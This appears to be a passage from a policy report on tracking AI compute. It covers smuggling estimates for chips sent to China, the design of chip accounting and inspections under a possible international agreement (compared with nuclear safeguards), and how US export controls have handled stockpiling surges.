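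The result depends on the detection rate. At 10% the total would be 1.5 million, and at 80% it would be 190,000. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI relied on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators detect about 25% and 33%, respectively. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80%, but a footnote gives 10 to 60%.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips. With typical values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, the total is 120,000 chips, or about 145,000 after adding chips that bypass the sellers. The full model gives a cumulative median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, partly because a few very large sellers can greatly raise the total.

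Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the first. This makes the combined range narrower than either model's range. The narrowing would be justified if the models' errors were independent, but both models rely on the same few journalists, and several cases appear in both. The true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. This earlier estimate was much lower mainly because it covered only one year. Its model combined small purchases by shell companies with large ones by cloud companies acting as fronts. As a rough check, CNAS found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China, which implied about 100,000 H100s in stock. ChinaTalk later added an estimate for 2025. The table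 uses Epoch AI's comparison of the medians.

| | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimate, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (CNAS) | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

For 2024, Epoch AI estimates about 25% more smuggled chips than CNAS but about 50% more compute, because it assumes that smugglers brought in more H100s and H200s and fewer of the older A100s. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100-equivalent, which added nearly 40,000 H100-equivalents to its total.

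A single new case can change these figures considerably. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents in response to news of the Supermicro charges. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, Fernholz attributes a much higher figure to Epoch AI, about two million chips for 2024 and 2025. That is more than four times the chip count in Epoch AI's April estimate, so the higher figure may cover a wider category.

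### How soon each method would show a surge

Customs data can show a surge within weeks because many countries publish them monthly. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, nearly five times the figure a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The data could not show whether the machines would stay in Malaysian data centres or go on to China.

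Satellite images can show a data center under construction a year or more before it opens. Once the building is finished, they can show within weeks that it has started running, if someone photographs it at the right time. Epoch AI saw one building at Horinger apparently idle in March 2026 and running in May, so it could have started at any time in between. If a state installed chips in many small existing buildings, analysts would probably see nothing.

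Companies publish results quarterly, some weeks after the quarter ends, though Huawei's results may not show how many AI chips it sold. Wafer production increases six to nine months before the resulting chips are running, so wafer data could give the earliest warning. But outsiders often learn of an increase late, and their estimates of SMIC's current output still differ by a factor of two. Official totals may follow within months, unless the government stops publishing them.

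Court records are the slowest source of evidence for these estimates. On 1 October 2026, American prosecutors announced the arrest of a computer dealer over servers allegedly sent to China in 2023 and 2024. A surge in smuggling that began now might not appear in an indictment until 2028.

None of these methods would reliably detect a state pooling the chips it already has, because the number of chips would not change and their power use might hardly change. Cloud companies' billing records could show the transfer almost immediately, but the state would control access to those records.

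Old data also cause errors when nothing unusual is happening. Suppose the latest figures, six months old, put a country's stock at one million H100-equivalents, and the stock triples every year. The current stock is then:

1 million × 3^0.5 = 1.73 million

An analyst who used the old figure unchanged would miss 42% of the chips. If the stock had started growing fivefold a year just after the data were collected, it would already be 2.24 million. The analyst who assumed threefold growth would be too low by a factor of 1.3, and the error would compound with every year without new data:

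Error factor = (true yearly growth ÷ assumed yearly growth)^(years since the data)

| Years since the data | Forecast at threefold growth | Actual stock at fivefold growth | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 million | 2.2 million | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 million | 11.2 million | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 15.6 million | 55.9 million | 3.6 |

The growth rate is hard to measure. If two yearly estimates are each off by a factor of 1.5 in opposite directions, a true tripling could look like 1.3-fold or almost sevenfold growth. An analyst who misses the same share of chips every year will still get the growth rate right, even though the total is too low. But that share is likely to change during a rapid expansion, because a state that wants to hide its expansion will add chips where outsiders have the least data.

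## What accounts under an international agreement must record

Outside analysts have to infer a country's stock of AI chips from trade data, photographs and court cases. Inspectors under an international agreement could ask for accounts and check them on site, but no governments have signed such an agreement for AI chips. People designing one often start from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors schedule visits according to how fast a state could build a bomb.

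### Breakout time in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, counts material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity, roughly the amount a state would need for its first bomb, is 8 kg of plutonium or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into bomb parts, and sets a "timeliness goal" for how quickly its inspectors should detect a diversion.

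| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure unirradiated compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals are a compromise with cost. A state that diverted metal could finish the parts before the month was up.

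The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers applied the same reasoning to production capacity. American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. This breakout time is roughly:

Breakout time = (enrichment work for one bomb − work already done on the stockpile) ÷ work the centrifuges can do in a year

Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment. The agreement let Iran enrich with 5,060 basic centrifuges, each doing perhaps 0.8 units a year. Iran could also keep 300 kg of a low-enriched uranium compound, which had already taken about 1,000 units to enrich. The centrifuges could do the remaining work of about 4,000 units at a rate of about 4,050 a year, so breakout would take about a year. A limit on centrifuges alone would have failed, because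 a large enough stockpile can cut the remaining work to almost nothing.

The agreement also covered idle capacity and the production of centrifuge parts. Iran took about 13,000 centrifuges out of service and stored them under IAEA monitoring, and inspectors watched the workshops that made the parts. Iran ended this monitoring in 2021, after the United States left the agreement. The IAEA later reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about centrifuge production, meaning it could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made.

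### Where the comparison fails

No fixed amount of compute marks the point of danger in the way that physics fixes the amount of plutonium in a bomb. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a compute limit set today would, in two years, allow a level of performance that now requires eight times the limit. Hidden chips would become more useful for the same reason, although they would also fall behind newer hardware.

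Chips are numerous, and factories make them continuously for lawful customers. The stock has been growing so fast that a declaration covering every chip when it was made would omit most of the world's chips within about a year. Chips also leave no trace in a warehouse once they are removed, whereas inspectors can wipe a surface in an enrichment plant and learn from microscopic particles how far someone enriched uranium there.

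Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can count them exactly. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant is designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1% measurement error would come to about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Checking serial numbers avoids this error, provided that every chip was registered when it was made.

### Tracking chips and what they do

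The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has published two detailed proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because chips come from a narrow supply chain. Covert sites may be hard to detect, and improved methods of distributed training would let many small sites train a model together. Inspectors would first establish where the chips are, either through declarations and visits or by monitoring chip factories, and then make sure they stay there.

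Inspectors could start at once by counting chips and installing cameras, if states let them in. A more technical method has each chip send signed replies to servers in known places. The delay limits how far away the chip can be:

Maximum distance = round-trip delay × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the sender. This check requires no site visits and reveals only a rough location, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their signing keys well enough.

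A data centre could keep a register of its chips' work to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Inspectors would test the register by re-running samples of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The register would need to be very accurate. A site with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If 1% of those are unexplained, the chips could have performed about 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation.

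*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 operations, and runs above 10^24 would be banned. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used roughly 4 × 10^24, which is over that limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on compute ineffective.

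A threshold in operations allows a rough equivalent of the significant quantity:

Significant number of chips = threshold ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds between checks)

The table uses the H100's peak 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation.

| Time between checks | H100s needed for 10^24 operations | H100s needed for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 960 | 96,000 |
| 4 months | 240 | 24,000 |
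| 1 year | 80 | 8,000 |

Annual inspections must therefore be able to find groups of chips a twelfth as large as those that monthly inspections must find. Sixteen H100s would need five years to reach 10^24 operations. MIRI's limit leaves a margin for better algorithms and for several small groups of chips working together, although it looks extreme beside these figures.

Other proposals aim at larger projects. An overview that Heim (2025) co-wrote at the research institute RAND describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI development that uses thousands of high-end chips. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few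 years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes needs purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre that can check sensitive work without revealing it.

Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about the technology. They say that most of the methods they review need years of research, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often do without them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that existing laws rely partly on developers reporting on themselves, which does not replace outside checks.

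### The estimates in Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the most detailed scenario so far of a chip agreement in operation. In it, the United States and China adopt "Plan A", which delays superintelligence until 2040. Governments make AI research public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each country can destroy the other's computing capacity, which is meant to deter both from breaking the agreement.

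The short summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) puts the share of chips tracked at audited "whitesites" at 98.5%. A supplement to the plan on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% range) when the deal started, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

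These percentages of the stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents. The upper end is about the size of xAI's Colossus 1. But the deal starts several years later, when the stock is much larger. The plan's median estimate, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project, is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not far below the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated for all the chips in China at the end of 2025.

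The words "unambiguous evidence" also matter because American officials might have strong suspicions about a project that still falls within the estimate, and would have to decide whether to act on them. Larsen (2026) acknowledges in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that the team behind the plan had different intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

The plan assumes that engineers can develop the verification technology in one to two years, and that untrackable compute will not become feasible for about ten years. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman finds the schedule implausible. He points out that the project's assessment lists core work on physical inspection and reliable reporting as not started or behind schedule, yet the scenario goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. He also disputes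 the claim that the system is "trustless", because each side must still trust the other's first declaration.

That objection is serious, because later inspections cannot easily correct a false starting figure. Outside estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. An inspector could compare a Chinese declaration with the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers, but these would show only where the chips first went.

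### How much a state could add unseen

Even with a true starting figure, accounts begin to go out of date as soon as the inspectors leave. A simple formula gives an upper limit on what a state could add before its partners learn of it:

Unseen addition = stored chips + monthly output × surge multiple × months between inspection and report

Suppose a state has 200,000 unrecorded chips in storage and normally makes 100,000 a month, and that it can raise output to 1.4 times the normal rate. If four months pass between one inspection and the report on the next, it could add:

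200,000 + 100,000 × 1.4 × 4 = 760,000

Cutting the inspection delay from four months to one lowers the total by 420,000 chips, to 340,000. In this example, nothing else the partners could do would lower it as much. Recording the stored chips removes 200,000, and preventing the surge altogether removes 160,000.

The formula assumes the worst case, in which the state hides everything it makes after the inspection, though its ordinary customers would soon notice missing deliveries. If the state kept declaring its usual 100,000 a month and hid only the rest, it would secretly add 360,000 over four months.

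Turned around, the formula gives a breakout time:

Breakout time in months = (significant amount − stored chips) ÷ (monthly output × surge multiple)

If the partners regard 500,000 extra chips as significant, the state in the example needs 2.1 months to reach that number. Recording the stored chips lengthens this to 3.6 months. A four-month cycle of inspection and reporting would be too slow in either case. A one-month cycle would leave the partners between 1 and 2.5 months to respond.

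A constant surge multiple is a simplification. A new wafer takes five to six months to become a chip on sale, so a state with no reserves of parts cannot raise its output of finished chips in the first four months by starting more wafers. In that case, the unseen addition falls to 600,000. If the state has spare dies, spare memory and free packaging lines, the extra chips appear after about two months and the total is 680,000. After a year or more, converted lines and newly installed machines could raise the multiple well above 1.4. An inspector could not tell which of these cases applies from a record of finished chips alone.

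### What the accounts must list

The accounts should therefore cover everything that determines how large the surge is and how soon it begins. The times below come from the industry evidence on factories and data centres and assume that the other parts of the supply chain are ready.

| What to record | What a state could do with it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips in storage | Install them | Weeks to about three months |
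| Unpackaged logic dies and HBM | Package them into chips | About two months |
| Unfinished wafers of AI chips | Complete them | Up to six months |
| Idle lines and lines making other chips | Start more AI wafers | Five to six months to the first chips |
| Machines in storage and empty fab buildings | Equip new lines | About a year before production |
| Powered sites without chips | Run new chips without waiting for a grid connection | As soon as chips arrive |
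| Trained staff | Operate or install any of the above | Depends on where they now work |

Dies and memory have to appear as separate entries, because the scarcer one sets the limit:

Chips from stored parts = the smaller of (dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

If a chip needs two dies and eight memory stacks, a million dies and two million stacks make 250,000 chips, and half of the dies are left over until more memory arrives. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stockpiled a year's worth of high-bandwidth memory because news of the American controls leaked almost six months before they took effect. Treaty negotiations would probably give at least as much warning, so the first declaration would have to include parts bought during the talks.

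Inspectors need to know each production line's designed capacity and actual output, since the difference is how much more the line could produce if it ran at full capacity. They also need to know what each line makes, because most of the capacity that could be converted to AI chips makes chips for phones and other products, and an agreement that inspected only AI chip lines would miss it. Machines in storage need an entry too, as Iran's stored centrifuges did.

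Data-centre accounts should separate idle chips from empty racks with power, and name both the owner and the user of each block of chips.

Staffing is the hardest entry to check because a state can move engineers without leaving a trace in a register of machines. But a list that omits staff will sometimes overstate capacity, as it would have for the American aluminium mills that had lost their workers in 1944. Shift rosters matter most for packaging, installation and building work, where extra crews can raise output.

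The entries have to balance from one inspection to the next. Nuclear inspectors calculate "material unaccounted for", and the same sum works for chips:

Missing chips = opening stock + production + imports − exports − destroyed chips − closing stock

Suppose a country starts the year with ten million chips, makes three million, exports 500,000 and reports 200,000 destroyed. If inspectors then count 12.2 million, 100,000 are missing. Unless inspectors see the destroyed chips, this result relies on the state's own report of them. A country with ten million chips that wrote off 2% a year without evidence could remove 200,000 from the accounts each year while still using them.

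Accounts probably don't need to record phones and home computers yet. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of Plan A, cites the plan's estimate that a state would have to link 5 to 10% of the world's phones and home computers to train one leading model. Under the plan, limits would be considered if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s.

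### The cost of inspection

Astral Codex Ten argues that Plan A's rules resemble ordinary industrial regulation. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and accept inspections, much as American makers and sellers of addictive medicines do now. The blog guesses that this would raise chip prices by a few per cent and move the chip industry from about averagely regulated, by American standards, to among the 5% of industries with the strictest regulation.

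The comparison is reasonable for counting chips, but it doesn't account for the inspectors being foreign. Competitors could learn a great deal about TSMC or Samsung from a list of idle production lines, yields and unfinished wafers, and a rival government could use the same list to choose which plants to attack or sabotage in a war. Friedman expects states to worry that the other side will use inspections to gather intelligence. He adds that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and would bargain over access to plants that the two great powers do not control.

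Checks on how people use the chips are more intrusive. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that governments could read most of what passes through AI systems. The plan guarantees that companies will not store users' requests, but the guarantee covers only 100,000 H100-equivalents of chips worldwide. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if the guarantee covered a much larger share. Checking latent capacity is less intrusive, since an inspector can count dies, machines and powered sites without reading anyone's data.

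### False alarms

Frequent checks at many sites will produce false alarms. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 sites every month, and each test has a 1% chance of wrongly signaling a violation and a 90% chance of catching a real one. If one site is breaking the rules, inspectors can expect about ten false alarms a month and 0.9 true ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. Retesting the flagged sites with a second test of the same accuracy would raise the share of real alarms to 89%, but only if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. This is a good reason to use the independent methods in Heim's overview.

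The second test takes time. The Iran agreement allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspicious site. The state in the earlier example, which makes 140,000 chips a month, would make another 110,000 in that time.

Under Plan A, a mistake could do great damage, because the agreed response to a violation may end with the destruction of data centres. The plan places Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side can reach them. Friedman warns that these sites invite a first strike during a false alarm, since a government that waits may lose them. *Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas evidence of dangerous AI would probably come from experts who disagree. It also faults the plan for having no procedure to settle disputes before data centres are destroyed. A Plan A author replied that even a loosely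 structured agreement would improve on the present situation, and invited better designs.

A published scale of responses would help. It could start with a request for records, then move to a visit within days, and then to a temporary halt at the site. Accounts of latent capacity would also prevent some false alarms, because an inspector who already knew about a half-converted production line would not mistake its first output for a secret programme.

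### Large permitted stocks

Plan A slows progress in algorithms but lets monitored compute grow enormously, with a limit of 100 billion H100-equivalents for one large class of use. Larsen reports that the researcher Tom Davidson criticizes this as "dry tinder", because governments could quickly turn all the permitted chips to forbidden work if the agreement collapsed.

Plan A puts the chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%, according to Friedman. That is roughly 6% a year if the risk is spread evenly. If the permitted stock of chips grew by half every year, a collapse after five years would release 7.6 times as much compute as a collapse at the start. The first of those chips could change tasks within days, which would make breakout times calculated from factory output irrelevant. Plan A would eventually address this with software that lets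 either country halt the chips, but the software may not be ready in time.

One argument for permitting a large stock of compute is that algorithms leak to covert projects, while compute does not. A hidden project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would have 0.5% as much compute as a permitted stock of 300 million, but 7.5% as much as a stock held at 20 million. A smaller permitted stock therefore requires better detection of hidden chips.

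In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor preferred heavy restrictions on the supply of compute and thought these alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Larsen concedes that an agreement of this kind would be easier to enforce. It also seems safer if the agreement has close to an even chance of failing within a decade, since fewer chips would be available for a race after it failed.

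But limiting output without removing the machines would create latent capacity. A plant that can make 100,000 chips a month but is allowed to make only 10,000 has a surge multiple of 10 instead of 1.4. Once new wafers had passed through production, four months at full speed would yield 400,000 chips, as many as if the limit had never existed. To prevent this kind of surge, the Iran agreement required Iran to disconnect its surplus centrifuges and put them in monitored storage. Surplus chipmaking machines would need the same treatment, and reinstalling them would take about a year.

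## How export controls have met surges, and how they could be designed for them

Unlike inspections, export controls don't need the agreement of the target country's government, because the supplier's government enforces them on its own companies. But buyers often learn of a control months before it takes effect and use the time to stock up.

### American controls since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American export controls. Its October 2022 rules covered advanced chips, the machines that make them, and help from American engineers. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia got under the second limit by blowing fuses on A100 chips, which slowed their connections but left their processing power intact, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export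 Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. It sold these chips to China as the A800, and later sold a similar version of the H100, the H800.

American officials had assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China. Former officials told CSIS that the government had recognised its mistake by December 2022. It did not close the gap until October 2023.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking tools to the controls, and put 140 companies and institutions on its blacklist, the Entity List. A month later it issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the foundry rule. The rule makes contract manufacturers such as TSMC treat advanced logic chips as controlled unless they can show otherwise, to keep Huawei from ordering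 through front companies again.

The AI diffusion rule, also from January 2025, went furthest. It required licences for AI chips almost everywhere and would have limited most countries to about 50,000 H100s over three years. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS sent a replacement for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The diffusion rule therefore stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026.

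Policy on sales to China also changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20, and in July it told Nvidia it would grant licences. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. A separate rule from September 2025 extended the blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it. The government suspended that rule for a year, starting in November 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025).

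The United States tightened its controls again on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. Until then, Chinese companies could legally rent American chips in South-East Asian data centres, as CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) explains. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list.

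The new rule may not last. BIS issued it on the day Trump left to meet President Xi, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Trump often threatens technology restrictions before such meetings. But the administration also faced pressure at home. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips.

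Congress could make some of these controls harder to reverse. It has considered four bills:

| Bill | What it would do | Step in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to the use of American chips through the cloud | Passed the House |
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks on exported AI chips and reports of suspected diversion | Passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously |
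| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips going to China | Passed the same committee |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American controls on chipmaking tools | Introduced |

In mid-November, Tang still described licence reviews by Congress and chip tracking as proposals.

### Buying ahead of a rule

Chinese companies have ordered chips early whenever they expected a control. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that four of them had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, most of it for delivery in 2024. The October 2023 rule stopped the 2024 deliveries. In early 2025 *The Information* reported $16 billion of Chinese orders for the H20 in three months. Most of those orders apparently never shipped, since Nvidia recorded only $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter when the licence requirement took effect, and none to customers in China in the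 next quarter.

Buyers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had more time to stockpile. Bloomberg reported the planned HBM controls in August 2024, and they took effect in December. Huawei bought most of its year's stockpile from Samsung, according to CSIS's sources.

China's purchases of chipmaking tools lasted longest. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022 and reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023. Japan's controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September, but ASML could use existing licences to ship some of its more advanced machines until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. In December, China imported $1.1 billion of Dutch lithography machines, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier. Its total spending on chipmaking equipment rose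 from about $28 billion in 2022 to nearly $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI.

These figures overstate the rush. ASML said it was filling old Chinese orders because other customers had delayed theirs, and many of the machines were for older kinds of chip. But the purchases mattered, because by December 2024 SMIC had enough Dutch lithography machines to make 85,000 wafers a month with its 14-nanometre and more advanced processes, according to CSIS. That was far more than it was making at the time.

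| Control | First public sign | In force | When supply fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, first rule | August 2022 | October 2022 | Little before the 2023 revision |
| Chips, revised rule | June 2023 | October to November 2023 | Within about a quarter |
| H20 licences | January 2025 | April 2025 | The next quarter |
| HBM | August 2024 | December 2024 | Expected in 2026, when stocks run out |
| Dutch lithography machines | January 2023 | September 2023, with some shipments until December | No visible fall in SMIC's output by 2026 |

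The protection that a stockpile gives is:

Months of cover = (stock at first warning + extra purchases before the rule) ÷ (monthly use − monthly supply from elsewhere)

Suppose a chip designer uses 100,000 memory stacks a month, buys 20,000 of them from domestic makers, imports the other 80,000, and has 200,000 in storage. If a ban stops imports without warning, the stored stacks make up the shortfall for 2.5 months. If the designer has four months' warning and triples its imports to 240,000 a month, it stores another 640,000 stacks, and its stock lasts 10.5 months after the ban begins. The warning therefore delays the shortage by 12 months, four because the ban starts later and eight because of the extra stock.

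Advance warning of export controls can also discourage investment. Buyers can hoard memory stacks, but investors are reluctant to finance a data centre that may stand empty. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported the remote-access rule shortly before it came out, but the industry had expected something like it for much longer. An adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* said that some Malaysian data-centre deals were on hold even before the announcement because lenders wanted to know when chips would arrive. An analyst cited in NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries* said that an earlier American rule had delayed project awards by six to seven months.

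### Why controls on tools act slowly

A finished chip can be in use within weeks or months of delivery, so a ban on chip sales soon reduces the compute that a country can add. A ban on chipmaking machines takes much longer to have an effect, because equipping a fab takes about a year and its first wafers take another six to nine months to become working compute. Even if the buyer had stored no machines, a complete ban on new ones would reduce additions to compute only after 18 to 21 months.

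The ban also leaves every installed machine running. Suppose a country makes 60,000 advanced wafers a month and had planned to raise that by 20,000 each year. Once the ban affects production, output stays at 60,000, which is 25% below plan after one year and 40% below after two. A ban on chip imports, by contrast, can eliminate a whole source of supply.

A ban on chipmaking tools can deny more compute than a chip ban over a longer period, because each machine would have made wafers for many years. It suits a government worried about China's position in 2030 but would do almost nothing about a surge that has already begun.

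Controls on spare parts and servicing work faster, since they reduce the hours that existing machines can run. If a lack of parts cut running time from 85% of the week to 60%, output would fall by 29%. The American rules of 2022 were a partial test. US toolmakers withdrew engineers from advanced Chinese fabs within days, yet SMIC kept producing 7-nanometre chips and later expanded. Chinese engineers could do some of the servicing, and Dutch and Japanese suppliers remained. A joint ban by all three countries would hurt more, though Chinese fabs could stockpile parts beforehand or take them from spare machines. Suppliers would also no longer see what the fabs were doing.

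### Matching the control to the surge

Each export control design slows some ways of expanding computing capacity and leaves others open. None stops a government from pooling the chips already on its territory, which is the quickest way to expand.

| Design | What it slows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | Imports of the fastest chips | Imports of more slow chips; domestic output |
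| Quantity cap | Total legal imports | Domestic output; smuggling; rental abroad |
| Memory controls | Turning new or converted logic capacity into AI chips | Stored and domestic memory; chips with slower memory |
| Ban on new tools | New plant and conversions that need extra machines | Longer hours and better yield on installed machines |
| Ban on parts and servicing | Longer hours and better yield | Stored parts; local repair |
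| Location verification | Smuggling | Rental abroad; chips sold earlier |
| Remote-access rules | Rental abroad | Chips already in the country; domestic output |
| Common allied start date | Purchases from the ally that acts last | Purchases before the date becomes known |
| Output triggers | Any growth that outsiders can measure in time | Hidden growth; redeployment of existing chips |

**Thresholds and caps.** American rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

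TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The H20's TPP is about 2,400, so a buyer needs almost seven H20s to match one H100 in processing power. CSIS cites reports that Nvidia shipped a million H20s to China in 2024. A per-chip threshold therefore makes an import surge more expensive but does not limit its size. A threshold on two measures is stronger if exceeding either one triggers the control, because a designer can then no longer avoid the control by reducing only the measure that is easier to sacrifice, as Nvidia did with the A800.

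A cap limits the size of a surge. The January 2026 rule restricts shipments of a chip to China to half the number shipped to American users, according to the Federal Register. But this allowance grows with American sales, and if the total includes chips sold in earlier years, an exporter could also use much of the allowance at once. A million H200s would give China about a million H100-equivalents, more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Because finished chips can be used soon after delivery, a change in American policy could add compute in China faster than Chinese factories could. A fixed yearly cap in H100-equivalents, divided into monthly amounts, would prevent such a jump.

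High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the best target for export controls while China produces little of it. CNAS proposes a whitelist, under which makers could sell HBM only to approved chip designers. Few companies have a legitimate use for HBM stacks sold separately from processors, so inspectors would have few buyers to check. The control would have been much more effective in August 2024, before Huawei had built up its stockpile, and it will become less effective if CXMT succeeds in making HBM in volume.

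An export control has to cover the tool that is scarce. According to CSIS, a lack of American etching, deposition and inspection equipment limited SMIC's 7-nanometre output in 2024, and the shortage of inspection tools also kept its yield low. Lithography was not the limit, because SMIC had bought so many machines early. If SMIC obtained the missing American equipment, it could use this latent capacity to expand without any new lithography machines.

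**Location verification.** The Chip Security Act would require exporters to fit chips with a way to confirm their location. Paper records have failed to do this reliably. CSIS cites a 2024 investigation by *The Information* that found smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers before an inspection. A signed electronic reply from the chip would be harder to fake than a label, if the chip protects its signing key. Nvidia offered customers location software in late 2025, but because it was optional, a smuggler would decline it.

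The checks would cover only newly sold chips, so they would be more useful against future smuggling than against the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled into China. But if the world's stock triples every year, chips sold before the checks began would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. Verification would also give investigators leads faster than court cases do, though BIS, which had fewer than 600 employees in early 2025, would have to follow them up while overseeing every other kind of export it controls.

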